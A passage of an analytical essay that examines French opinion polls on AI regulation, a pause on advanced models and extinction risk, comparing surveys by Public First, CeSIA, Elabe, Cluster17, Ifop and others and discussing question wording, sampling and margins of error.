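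This is the best evidence that policy goes against what the majority wants, because the question mentioned a drawback and a majority accepted it. It is less clear which policy the majority opposes. France voted for the AI Act, and respondents who put "effective regulations" first may have had that law in mind. The result is clearer evidence of opposition to the delays in the Digital Omnibus than of opposition to investment in data centres or in Mistral.

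### How many take the worst outcomes seriously

CeSIA stresses that French worries go beyond deepfakes and scams. In its survey, 78% said they were concerned that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of certain AI systems. These high figures are not surprising, since the survey asked about each danger directly and few people would call either unimportant. Still, most respondents did not dismiss these dangers as science fiction.

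Public First asked about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. In France, 26.6% saw a moderate risk, 23.5% saw a significant one, and 12.2% thought this outcome almost certain, for a total of 62.3%. Only 6.3% ruled out any risk. The other 31% or so presumably saw a small risk or did not know.

A majority of the French saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction from AI, but only 35.7% saw a significant risk or worse. Taken literally, a moderate risk of extinction would be an emergency, far worse than the risks that governments accept from nuclear power stations or aircraft. But respondents may have picked "moderate" because it was near the middle of the scale and sounded reasonable. The safest reading is that about a third consider the danger serious and another quarter are unwilling to rule it out.

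Public First also polled more than 2,000 adults each in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain. The American answers, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), are very close to the French ones.

| Answer | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity almost certain | 12.2% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 23.5% | 20% |
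| Moderate risk | 26.6% | 26% |
| Pause development | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue development | 33.4% | 31% |
| AI leaders believe their own warnings | 49.2% | about half |
| Their warnings are marketing | 25.4% | 26% |

The American sample was 2,064 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the only clear differences are that a larger share of Americans think destruction almost certain and a slightly larger share of the French call the risk significant. Landymore (2026) also reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% of Americans saw a very small risk or none. The headline goes further than the poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it.

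Loupia reports that only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less likely than the French to see at least a moderate risk of extinction. Yet Spain had the highest support for regulation of the seven countries in the YouGov study, and half of Spaniards in that study expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The two surveys were a year apart, but they suggest that demand for regulation need not come from fear of extinction, and that people can want strict rules for AI while expecting it to do more good than harm. Some of the French who want regulation probably think the same.

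Many defenders of the build-first position suspect that American laboratories exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. The last two rows of the table show that about a quarter of the French agree, while twice as many think the warnings are sincere. The suspicion is most common among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2%. Respondents who think the warnings are sincere do not necessarily believe they are correct.

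### Agreement across parties and ages

CeSIA calls the agreement across party lines an anomaly in French politics. On acceleration, low overall support makes that agreement almost inevitable, because when only 8% of a sample want it, no party whose voters make up more than 16% of the sample can have a majority in favour. A more demanding test is whether similar shares of each party's voters want a slowdown, and the Public First poll gives a rough answer.

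According to Levy, 55.8% of voters for the New Popular Front, the left-wing alliance of the 2024 parliamentary elections, wanted a pause. So did 50.6% of voters for Ensemble, Macron's own coalition, and 48.4% of voters for the National Rally. The gap of about seven points between left and far right could be partly chance, since each group probably contains a few hundred people. All three figures are at or above the national one, so support for a pause must have been weaker among people who voted for other parties or did not vote.

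The Ensemble figure is the most useful one for CeSIA's case. About half of Ensemble's supporters wanted to stop work on the most advanced models, two points more than the country as a whole. If the government's approach to AI reflected what its supporters wanted, they should have been keener than other people to continue. The United States has a similar gap between leader and voters: Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, but 60% of his voters see at least a moderate risk. American voters were more divided over what to do, however. The Express Tribune reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted a pause, against 44% of Trump voters, a difference about twice as large as the one between the French left and the National Rally. According to Landymore, 40% of Trump voters wanted to continue building powerful AI for its benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters.

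The results by age are relevant to an objection from Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy work at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology. In Politico, Chilson described the fear as a classic technology panic and suggested that it would pass as people gained more experience with AI. Data on AI use give this some support. In the French sample, 22% never used AI and another 14.2% used it less than a few times a month. Gérard and colleagues also found that non-users were particularly critical of AI's effects.

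French people aged 18 to 24 have the most experience with AI of any age group, and they are also the most likely to want a pause. In that group, only 4.8% never use AI and 55.3% want a pause. If unfamiliarity explained the wish for a pause, they should be the least likely to want one. The sample probably includes only about 200 of them, so the true share who want a pause could be several points lower. They also differ from older people in many ways besides their use of AI, and may, for example, worry more about finding a first job. Even so, their answers give Chilson no evidence that experience with AI will make the demand for a pause go away.

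### What people would give up

The argument is weakest on another question in the Public First poll, which was whether France should accept falling behind for the sake of more responsible and safer AI. Among the French, 42.6% said yes and 40.2% said no. The 2.4-point lead could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so the result is effectively a tie. In Britain and Canada, about 53% accepted a delay.

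Half of the French men (50.3%) refused to let France fall behind, compared with 31% of the women. This is by far the widest French split that Levy reports, much wider than the one between parties over a pause. Dessewffy also found men more positive about AI than women in all nine countries he studied, and suggested that women may suffer most from deepfakes and harassment. That could explain why women want safer AI, but it explains less well why men care more about France's rank, which may reflect attitudes to competition as much as attitudes to AI.

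Support for caution appears to fall as its drawbacks affect the French more directly. Nearly eight in ten accept international bans on dangerous uses, and large majorities want audits and incident reports, which mainly burden companies. At least 55% put regulation first even if AI develops more slowly. About 48% would pause the most advanced models, and 43% would accept France falling behind. Three pollsters asked these questions at different times, so this is not a controlled comparison. A pause is also a more drastic measure than regulation, regardless of its drawbacks. Still, at least one in nine of those who wanted a pause did not say they would accept France falling behind.

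A defender of CeSIA could reasonably respond to the tie by pointing out that CeSIA asks France to work for international agreements, and that France need not lose its place under an agreement that binds every country. A person could consistently want all countries to stop at once and refuse to let France stop alone. In that case, the 40.2% object to a unilateral sacrifice rather than to safety. But this answer makes the public's support depend on whether other countries join. If the United States or China refused, the French government would face the choice on which its citizens are evenly divided.

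Some people may also not see a slower pace as much of a sacrifice, because they expect AI to do economic harm. France was the only country of the seven YouGov surveyed where more people expected AI to harm the European economy (36%) than to help it (22%). The government would say that they are mistaken about the benefits, and that they might answer differently if they believed its forecast of several hundred billion euros in extra output. IE University found that 71% of Europeans would rather spend public money on priorities such as education and health than on AI to stay competitive, but this also does not show that they would pay for a slowdown.

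Other surveys suggest that views on AI rules change with the consequences people have in mind. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that presented respondents with different effects of AI on employment. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. It fell sharply among voters on both the left and the right when AI also created new jobs. If the French react the same way, a government that could show that AI was creating jobs might win over part of the majority for regulation without changing its policy. Majorities in all 11 countries also wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which gives CeSIA's position some support.

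The argument also depends on people holding their views firmly. A firm opinion stays much the same when someone hears a good counter-argument, or when a pollster asks again six months later. These three polls recorded French respondents' answers only once, so they cannot show whether the opinions would last.

An American poll suggests that people who fear AI may still not vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In total, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely or possible and still ranked other issues higher. "Don't care" is the wrong description, because people can care about a risk and still give other issues priority.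 But if the French are similar, most of those who fear that AI will destroy humanity will not choose a president on that basis.

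## The case that the French are undecided more than alarmed

Other polls suggest that the French are less alarmed. Most now use AI, many expect it to do some good, and nearly all want the law to control it, but a large share are undecided about it overall. If this reading is right, the public disagrees with the government more about rules than about speed, and either the government or CeSIA could still win over the undecided.

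### The people in the middle

Dessewffy bases this view on the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries of continental Europe. In France, 44% were neutral about AI's merits or said they did not know. The share was between 41% and 45% in Hungary, Italy, Poland and Germany. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% across continental Europe.

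Dessewffy concludes that many continental Europeans, unlike Americans and Britons, have not formed a view of AI. Both groups want rules. In his account, Americans and Britons want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they are still judging. He suggests that Europeans have had fewer fights over data centres and have not yet seen a wave of job losses, so the harms of AI are still largely hypothetical to them. If that is the reason, French opinion could quickly turn against AI once those harms arrive.

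The 44% includes both people who answered "don't know" and people who weighed the good against the harm and found them about equal. The first group may have no opinion, but the second has a settled one. The other 56% took a side. Dessewffy does not say how many of the French saw harm. If the share was close to the continental 35%, and if both figures come from the same question, only about a fifth of the French were positive, and those who saw harm still outnumbered them.

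Elabe polled 1,503 adults in metropolitan France on 1 and 2 June 2026 for the Hauts-de-France region. It asked whether AI was first of all a threat or an opportunity, and offered no middle answer. *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显* (罗, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that 54% chose threat and 45% chose opportunity.

Two Cluster17 polls suggest how people with mixed views of AI answer when they can't choose "both". In April 2023, Cluster17 let respondents say that AI was both progress and a danger for humanity, and 51% did. Another 28% called it only a danger and 8% only progress. In February 2025, Cluster17 dropped "both" but kept "neither", and 49% called AI progress, 25% a threat and 26% neither. The share who saw AI as a danger or threat barely changed, while the share who chose "progress" rose by 41 points. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in 22 months, so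 most of the rise probably comes from removing "both".

These figures fit Elabe's better than they seem to. If everyone who answered "neither" in Cluster17's poll had been pressed and chosen "threat", "threat" would have led by 51% to 49%. The two polls were worded differently and taken 16 months apart, so this is only a plausible reconstruction. It suggests that about a quarter of the French are hostile to AI, just under half are favourable, and the rest are doubtful enough to choose "threat" if they have to choose.

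*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Americans also choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37% did in Pew's survey, but 52% were still negative and only 9% positive. French polls differ even on which side leads. Progress led threat by 24 points in Cluster17's 2025 poll, while opportunity trailed threat by nine in Elabe's. This inconsistency is probably the best evidence that many French people have not made up their minds about AI overall.

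### Afraid and unsure at once

The French can be undecided about AI and still feel strongly about it, as an Ipsos survey for the Entretiens de Royaumont, a French conference, shows. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of 11 countries, online, between 28 November and 1 December 2024. *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (Truchot, 2024) reports that 87% of the French agreed that nobody can really say what impact AI will have on our future, the highest share of any country in the survey. France also ranked first for fear of AI's impact on the world, at 73%.

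At least 60% of the French respondents in the Ipsos survey must have agreed with both statements, since 87% and 73% add up to 160%. Most were therefore both uncertain and afraid, which makes sense because not knowing where a powerful technology leads is a reason to fear it. This overlap weakens the contrast between undecided and alarmed, and with it Dessewffy's argument, which depends on a public that is waiting to see.

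The French were also less impressed by the benefits than his argument implies. Only 48% trusted AI to bring opportunities and solutions in the coming years, tied with Japan for the lowest of the 11 countries, and 59% agreed that AI was one of the greatest innovations in human history, compared with an average of about 71%. The sample excluded people over 65, but they use AI least, so including them would probably not have made the French more enthusiastic.

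The French were less afraid for themselves than these figures suggest. Truchot reports that 56% feared AI's impact on themselves and their families, 17 points fewer than feared its impact on the world. In all 11 countries, more people feared for the world than for themselves.

Much of the apparent indecision disappears when pollsters ask about particular uses. In February 2025, Cluster17 asked whether AI was an opportunity or a threat in five fields.

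| Field | Opportunity | Threat | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Industry | 59% | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| Education | 28% | 39% | 24% | 9% |
| Culture | 17% | 49% | 25% | 9% |
| News and information | 16% | 60% | 19% | 5% |

Someone who welcomes AI in hospitals but dreads it in the news can't easily give a single verdict on AI in general. "Both" describes that person's view well, and "neither" is a reasonable second choice. Only 5% to 10% said they did not know what to think about any given field, so many of the people in the middle are better described as ambivalent than undecided.

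A poll on AI in politics gave similar results. In a study by the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République (2026), carried out on 16 and 17 July 2026, 40% of respondents called AI a risk for democracy, 5% an opportunity to improve democratic debate, 38% both and 17% neither. More than half chose both or neither, but among the rest pessimists outnumbered optimists by eight to one. In the same study, only 7% accepted AI-made campaign posters without restriction, while 40% accepted them provided that a label disclosed the use of AI.

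### Rules and development together

Many French people take the same attitude to AI as a whole and will accept it if somebody controls it. In the Ipsos survey, 94% wanted the law to protect people from aggressive commercial uses of AI, and nearly as many wanted it to protect confidential information and individual freedoms. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because Truchot's statements did not mention any drawback of regulation.

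Elabe did mention that strong rules might slow innovation, and respondents were divided. According to Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026), 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, and 43% preferred rules that kept a balance with innovation. YouGov's survey the previous autumn had found a clear majority for regulation, but the alternative it offered was free development. Some of the people CeSIA counts on appear to prefer a compromise when offered one. Still, 46% chose strong rules even with that option available.

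Pollsters often make people choose between rules and development, which hides how many want both. In 2023, Ifop asked separately whether states should impose binding rules and whether the French state should do more to support generative AI in companies. Gérard and colleagues combined the two subjects in a May 2025 poll for Google and Euralia, which asked 1,025 people to choose among four European policies. A majority (52%) wanted the EU to make AI development an important issue while regulating it strictly. Another 24% considered AI one tool among others and not an absolute priority, 13% wanted the EU to slow AI down, and 11% wanted massive investment with flexible rules.

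This result is the strongest support for Dessewffy's view. Most people neither wanted a slowdown nor shared the government's enthusiasm, and 73% agreed that France needed AI to remain economically competitive. But only 11% wanted massive investment and flexible rules, close to the 8% who chose acceleration in CeSIA's survey a year later. Google and CeSIA want very different things from the public, but the polls they paid for both found that only about one person in ten supported an all-out push on AI.

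Cluster17 has asked the same question about regulation twice, so its polls show one of the few real trends in French opinion on AI. Between April 2023 and February 2025, support for regulating AI's development fell from 80% to 74%, and support for preventing its development fell from 8% to 5%. Support for letting it develop freely rose from 6% to 14%. A large majority still wanted rules, but opinion had moved toward the government's position. This shift came before the Paris summit, since the second poll ended on 7 February.

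Most of that movement was in the centre and on the right. In the first poll, only 4% of Marine Le Pen's 2022 voters wanted free development. In the second, 19% of people who had voted for her party, the National Rally, in the 2024 European elections did. The figure for the radical left stayed at 5%. Dessewffy warns the European left against importing an American argument in which the left is identified with fear of AI and the right with the future. The French figures could be an early sign of that argument, although 65% of National Rally voters still wanted regulation.

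### Who is worried

Cluster17 sorts people into 16 value groups, or "clusters", by their attitudes to the economy, immigration, the environment, Europe and authority, so two people of the same age and income can belong to different groups. Each group contains between 4% and 10% of the population, or roughly 60 to 150 respondents in the 2025 poll. The margin of error for each group is around ten points, so only large differences between groups are meaningful.

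The table gives the share of respondents who called AI only a danger in 2023 and the share who called it a threat in 2025. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the answer options changed and Cluster17 replaced three of its groups between the polls.

| Group | Description | Danger, 2023 | Threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | | 28% | 25% |
| Below the baccalauréat | left school without the main secondary diploma | 41% | 37% |
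| Five or more years of higher education | | 11% | 15% |
| Réfractaires | mostly working-class, opposed to elites and the EU | 58% | 48% |
| Sociaux-Patriotes | against immigration, for public services | 47% | 48% |
| Révoltés | mostly young and working-class, for social justice | 33% | 52% |
| Solidaires | fairly young, egalitarian, for a different economic system | 25% | 29% |
| Multiculturalistes | young, highly educated, very progressive | 11% | 26% |
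| Sociaux-Démocrates | moderate left, pro-European | 6% | 15% |
| Centristes | well-off graduates, pro-European | 9% | 6% |

Hostility to AI is strongest among people who distrust elites, on both the left and the right. In 2025, about half of the Révoltés, who defend workers' rights, called AI a threat, as did about half of the Réfractaires, who worry about national identity. Occupation mattered as much as education in 2023, when 37% of manual workers and 38% of clerical and service employees saw AI only as a danger, compared with 13% of managers and professionals. Cluster17 concluded at the time that AI divided an optimistic elite from a more pessimistic working class.

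Differences by education complicate the idea of an undecided public. In 2023, 63% of people with five or more years of higher education answered "both", compared with 35% of those without the baccalauréat, who were more likely to see only danger. Graduates who say "both" have usually heard plenty about AI, so their answer probably doesn't mean they have no opinion.

In 2025, the Multiculturalistes, a well-educated left-wing group, were split almost evenly between calling AI progress (36%) and calling it neither progress nor a threat (37%). 90% wanted regulation, the highest share of any group. Many of them had chosen "both" in 2023, which may explain why the share calling AI a threat more than doubled once that answer was no longer offered.

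Among party electorates, the government's AI policy has its strongest support from voters for Renaissance, Macron's party. In February 2025, Cluster17 asked whether France should invest in AI as a priority or whether other sectors mattered more. Only 27% of respondents put AI first, but 56% of Renaissance voters did, and no other party's voters reached 50%. Among the groups Cluster17 uses to classify voters, only the Libéraux, the Centristes and the Traditionalistes, a conservative group attached to family and religion, had a majority for AI. The first two are richer and better educated than average, like the ministers and founders who make up the elite consensus. Renaissance voters also favoured caution, with 74% wanting regulation in the same poll.

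### Whether worry fades with use

The AI Commission plans to help people make AI their own, and Neil Chilson predicts that the fear will pass. Both assume that people become more comfortable with AI as they grow familiar with it. If they are right, the opinion gap should shrink without any change in policy, because use is growing quickly.

In May 2025, Gérard and colleagues found that people who often used AI viewed it much more favorably than people who never did. Among regular users, 82% said AI had positive effects on French society and 16% said it had negative ones. Among non-users, 16% said the effects were positive and 60% said they were negative. Non-users were also more likely to want the EU to slow AI down (28%, compared with 3% of regular users).

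Other differences between users and non-users explain part of this, but probably not much. YouGov found that 32% of French men and 21% of French women used AI at least weekly in their personal lives, and Elabe found that 86% of managers and 56% of manual workers used it. But in the Toluna Harris poll, women were only five points more likely than men to see negative effects on society, people without the baccalauréat were 12 points more likely than the best educated, and people over 65 were seven points more likely than the youngest adults. These differences are too small to account for most of the 44-point gap between regular users and non-users.

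The two main remaining explanations are that using AI makes people like it more, and that people who dislike AI refuse to use it. Both probably happen, but a single poll cannot measure how much each contributes.

Ifop's series for Talan is more informative because it covers the period when use took off. Ifop polled 1,008 people in May 2023 and 1,103 in March 2024, before the March 2025 poll. Across the three polls, the share of people using generative AI rose from 16% to 25% to 39%, and the share who had heard of it rose from 71% to 78% to 86%. Most use was still light in 2025, when only 15% said they used it very or fairly often.

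The share of people with fears can be estimated from the detailed tables. In May 2023, 75% of respondents with fears about generative AI had heard of it, as had 60% of those without fears and 71% of the whole sample. If *x* is the share with fears, then 75*x* + 60(1 − *x*) = 71, which gives *x* ≈ 0.73. In March 2025, Ifop found that 49% of those with fears, 59% of those without and 51% of everyone knew precisely what generative AI was. The same calculation with these figures gives about 80%, and using the share with only a vague idea of generative AI gives about 77%. Rounding in the tables could shift these estimates by seven points or more, so they do not show that fear rose, but they suggest that it did not fall much, even though use had more than doubled.

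AI systems became more capable over those two years, and news about them may have created new fears as quickly as use removed old ones, hiding any calming effect. The series is also consistent with critics avoiding AI, in which case the least worried people took it up first and nobody needed to change their mind.

Ifop's tables also show that people without fears about AI are less likely to have heard of generative AI, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. In 2023, 40% of those without fears had never heard of generative AI, compared with 25% of those with fears. Two years later, 29% of those with no fears at all had never heard of it, about twice the national figure. Some of the calm in French opinion therefore comes from people who are new to the subject, and learning more could worry them.

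Among people who knew about generative AI in 2023, fears did not keep many from using it. Ifop found that 21% of those with fears used it, compared with 30% of those without. The gap was far larger in the Toluna Harris poll, perhaps because the two polls asked about different things. A person can fear some consequences of AI and still judge it useful on the whole.

Values seem to shape opinions of AI at least as much as experience does. In Cluster17's 2025 poll, the Solidaires were the group most likely to have tried AI, at 76%, yet only 37% of them called it progress. Among the Centristes, 57% had tried it and 72% called it progress. The Solidaires want a break with the current economic system, and a good experience with a chatbot does not resolve concerns about who will profit from AI.

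Young adults are the hardest group for either side to explain. They use AI most, and in 2025 they liked it most. Gérard and colleagues found that 60% of those aged 18 to 24 saw positive effects on society, against 39% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups differed less in the share who saw negative effects (35% against 42%) than in the share who gave no opinion (5% against 19%). Familiarity with AI may reduce indecision more than it reduces worry.

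In the same poll, only 11% of the young wanted the EU to slow AI down, slightly fewer than in the whole population. Sixteen months later, in the Public First poll, they were the age group most supportive of a pause. Perhaps they changed their minds as AI advanced and entry-level jobs looked less secure. The question also changed, since the 2025 poll offered strict regulation as an alternative to a slowdown, and 42% of them chose it. The samples of young adults are also small, probably little more than 100 people in the Toluna Harris poll. A simpler explanation is that the two answers may not conflict, because a pause on the most advanced models would leave today's chatbots in place, and a student who relies on one would lose little by supporting it.

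Comparisons between countries do little to show how AI use relates to fear. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. In Mandate's survey, however, 37% of Britons used chatbots each week, compared with 65% of Spaniards, and Dessewffy reads the low use in Britain and the United States as a sign of scepticism. Countries also differ in wealth, media and labour markets, any of which could affect both use and fear.

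### What would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to interview a large group of French non-users twice, a year apart, and compare those who had started using AI with those who had not. If using AI makes people less worried, the new users' worry should have fallen between the interviews. If critics avoid AI, the new users should already have been less worried than the others at the first interview and should have changed little since. Ifop drew a new sample for each wave, so its series can track national opinion but cannot show whether any individual's views changed.

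An experiment would be more convincing, because people may take up AI around the time of another change in their lives, such as a new job. An employer about to introduce an AI assistant could give it to a randomly chosen half of its staff six months before the others, and ask everyone the same questions at the start and end of that period. Any difference that appeared between the halves would be due to the assistant. The result would apply mainly to office workers, who are not the group in France most hostile to AI.

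Either test would need separate questions about usefulness, everyday harms and extreme risks. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year learns whether it writes good letters and how often it makes things up, which could reasonably change their view of AI at work or in schools. They get much less evidence about whether people could control a far more powerful system. If the chatbot improves quickly during the year, they might become more afraid of its successors even as they come to like it more.

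## How far the answers depend on the question, the date and the sponsor

In September 2026, 62.3% of French respondents told Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In August 2025, YouGov had asked people in nine Western countries, including France, to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 9% to 16% in each country picked AI. Both results could be quoted accurately to support opposite claims about how worried the public is.

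### Two answers about extinction

YouGov published its result as a range across the nine countries, so the French figure for AI is between 9% and 16%. Nuclear war came first in every country, with 53% to 65%. YouGov interviewed its 1,002 French respondents between 20 and 28 August 2025, according to the tables for that month's European survey.

In the American part of the survey, YouGov (2025) let people select "up to three" causes from a list. Besides nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, the list included the bees dying out, a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, with 16%.

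Public First asked how large the risk from AI was, while YouGov asked how AI compared with other dangers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war, 10% from climate change, 8% from a pandemic and 5% from AI can call the AI risk moderate, or even significant, and still leave it out of a top three. Many respondents also saw nuclear war as a near prospect. Global News reports YouGov polling in six countries, including France, in which 41% to 55% expected another world war within five to ten years. At least two-thirds in each country thought such a war would involve nuclear weapons.

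The limit of three picks is only part of the explanation. The American percentages add up to about 208, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know", so people who named any cause named 2.3 on average. At least a third of them must have used fewer than three picks, so a good many left AI out even though they had room for it. If the French answered in the same way, "moderate" probably meant something fairly mild to part of the 62.3%. The share who told Public First that destruction was almost certain, 12.2%, is much closer to the share who picked AI from YouGov's list.

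People also express more worry when they rate dangers one at a time than when they choose from a list. In 2023, YouGov found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When Americans had to choose from the 2025 list, 2% picked that danger. One American in ten was concerned about all nine dangers in the 2023 survey, which suggests that some people say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster mentions.

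Asking for a probability can reveal differences that asking for a top three hides. Rethink Priorities (2024), an American research organisation, asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. People who gave either answer could have left AI out of a top three, but the two groups would be unlikely to agree on what the government should do.

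People may want the government to prepare for a danger even if they rank it low. Only 16% of British respondents in a 2022 YouGov survey thought the bees dying out was one of the most likely causes of extinction, yet 72% wanted the country to prepare for it. YouGov's ranking is therefore poor evidence that the French would oppose precautions against AI. It is better evidence that extinction by AI is a weak campaign theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports that reading. It describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group and the risks to jobs and children did best.

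AI can still rank high among people's concerns when the question isn't about extinction. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports another Public First poll, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries including France. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security.

### Slowing, pausing and regulating

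The polls on what to do about AI differ at least as much as those on extinction. The table compares the questions most often quoted in the French debate.

| Poll | Answers offered | Cost mentioned | Middle answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionWay for CeSIA | Accelerate, slow strongly, pause temporarily, and others that CeSIA did not publish | None reported | Probably, since half the sample chose something else | 8% accelerate, 42% slow strongly or pause |
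| Public First for Politico, on pace | Pause the most advanced models, or continue for the benefits | Lost benefits, by implication | None reported, but 18.3% took neither side | 48.3% pause, 33.4% continue |
| Public First for Politico, on competition | Accept or refuse France falling behind for safer AI | France falls behind | None reported, but 17.2% took neither side | 42.6% accept, 40.2% refuse |
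| Elabe for Hauts-de-France | Strong rules even if innovation slows, or rules balanced with innovation | Slower innovation, for strong rules only | The balanced rules are a compromise | 46% strong, 43% balanced |

The 42% in CeSIA's survey combines people who wanted a strong slowdown with those who wanted a temporary pause, so support for a pause alone was lower unless nobody chose the slowdown. The distinction matters to respondents, at least in the United States, where CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

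News reports differ on how Public First worded this answer. Levy writes that 48.3% of the French wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, and Molotov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian outlet Irta-fax, also describes a pause. But the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az (2026) describes the same answer as the view that AI has gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks. A pause is more likely, because the French, American and Ukrainian accounts all describe one. But if the answer did begin with "gone far enough", some people may have chosen it because they felt that way, without thinking much about a halt.

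Elabe's question was about rules, so it provides little evidence of opinion on a pause. The wording was also tilted slightly against strict regulation, because it gave strong rules a drawback, slower innovation, but gave none for the alternative, which included the attractive word "balance". The respondents who, according to Xinhua, chose strong rules had been told of this drawback, so their support is more convincing than support for a measure with no stated drawback.

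A question's wording can also favour caution. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten American voters preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents could choose caution without accepting that America would fall behind. Public First asked the French a question in which caution did mean falling behind, and they split almost evenly.

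### What the margin of error covers

In a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error for a share *p*, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In Public First's poll of 2,094 French respondents, 48.3% wanted a pause. The margin of error is 2.1 points, meaning that about 95 random samples in 100 would give a result within 2.1 points of the true figure. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 46.2% to 50.4%, so a very narrow majority for a pause is possible.

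The gap between two answers in the same poll has a larger margin, because one person who switches sides takes a vote from one answer and adds it to the other. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

The shares willing and unwilling to let France fall behind, 42.6% and 40.2%, are statistically tied. The 2.4-point difference has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the true result could be anything from a 6.3-point lead for those who accept a delay to a 1.5-point lead for those who refuse it. Elabe's three-point gap between strong and balanced rules is also a tie, because its margin is about 4.8 points. The 14.9-point lead for a pause over continued development has a margin of 3.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

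These margins are too small, even by the pollsters' own standards. If a sample contains too few young men, the pollster gives each of them more weight, and unequal weights make the result less precise. For the 1,128 Americans in YouGov's 2025 survey, the simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives a margin of 2.9 points, but YouGov reported 3.8. The usual correction explains the difference. YouGov's weights averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.851, so the correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.851²), or about 1.31. The 2.2-point margin that The Express Tribune gave for Public First's sample of 2,064 Americans matches the simple formula, so it apparently wasn't corrected. If the French weights varied as much as YouGov's American ones, the margins in the two cases above would grow to 2.8 and 5.1 points.

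A more basic problem is that both formulas assume random selection, and quota samples are not random. For its 2025 survey on AI, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education, region and voting, according to Ecommerce Germany's *AI in Germany*. Panel members may still differ from the rest of the country on other traits. A formula based on sample size cannot estimate the resulting error, and a bigger sample does not reduce it.

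Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison of American surveys for this reason. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless answers probably distort the French figures on a pause less. If one respondent in ten picked at random between two answers, a true share of 3% would appear as nearly 8%, but a true share of 48% would still appear as about 48%. A panel whose members are unusually fond of technology could distort both shares.

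### Agreement, concern and opinions formed on the spot

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the 1970s, the American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. About 57% of another group agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions were more to blame. If the form of the question had made no difference, the two shares would have added up to no more than 100%.

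This agreement bias inflates French figures that support either side. It probably raised both the 87% who agreed in the Ipsos poll that nobody can really say what AI will do to our future and the 73% who agreed in the Google-sponsored Toluna Harris poll that France needed AI to stay competitive. It matters less when people have to choose between two positions, so CeSIA's finding that most people put safety before performance is more reliable than the large majorities for each of its proposed rules.

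Questions about concern are also ambiguous. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that "how concerned are you" can mean how likely you think something is or how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI-made biological weapons are very unlikely can still call them a serious concern because so many people would die. The 78% who worried about such weapons in CeSIA's survey may include many people like this. Public First asked about the size of the risk, which is closer to asking about likelihood.

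People will also give opinions on things they have never considered. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered a view on it. Most French people use AI, so few of their answers about it are pure invention. But the political scientist John Zaller argued that people often build an answer from whatever comes to mind during the interview. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 40% of Americans said they had little or no understanding of the issues around AI, yet only 3% did not know how positive or negative they felt about it. Such answers reflect real feelings, but the wording of a question or the day's news can easily change them.

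### The week of the interviews

Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. It had not asked the French the same questions before, so nobody can say how much the news changed their answers. British polls give an idea of how large such an effect can be. In January 2022, 43% of the 1,747 adults in a survey by YouGov (2022) called nuclear war one of the most likely causes of extinction. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did, while the figures for other causes hardly changed.

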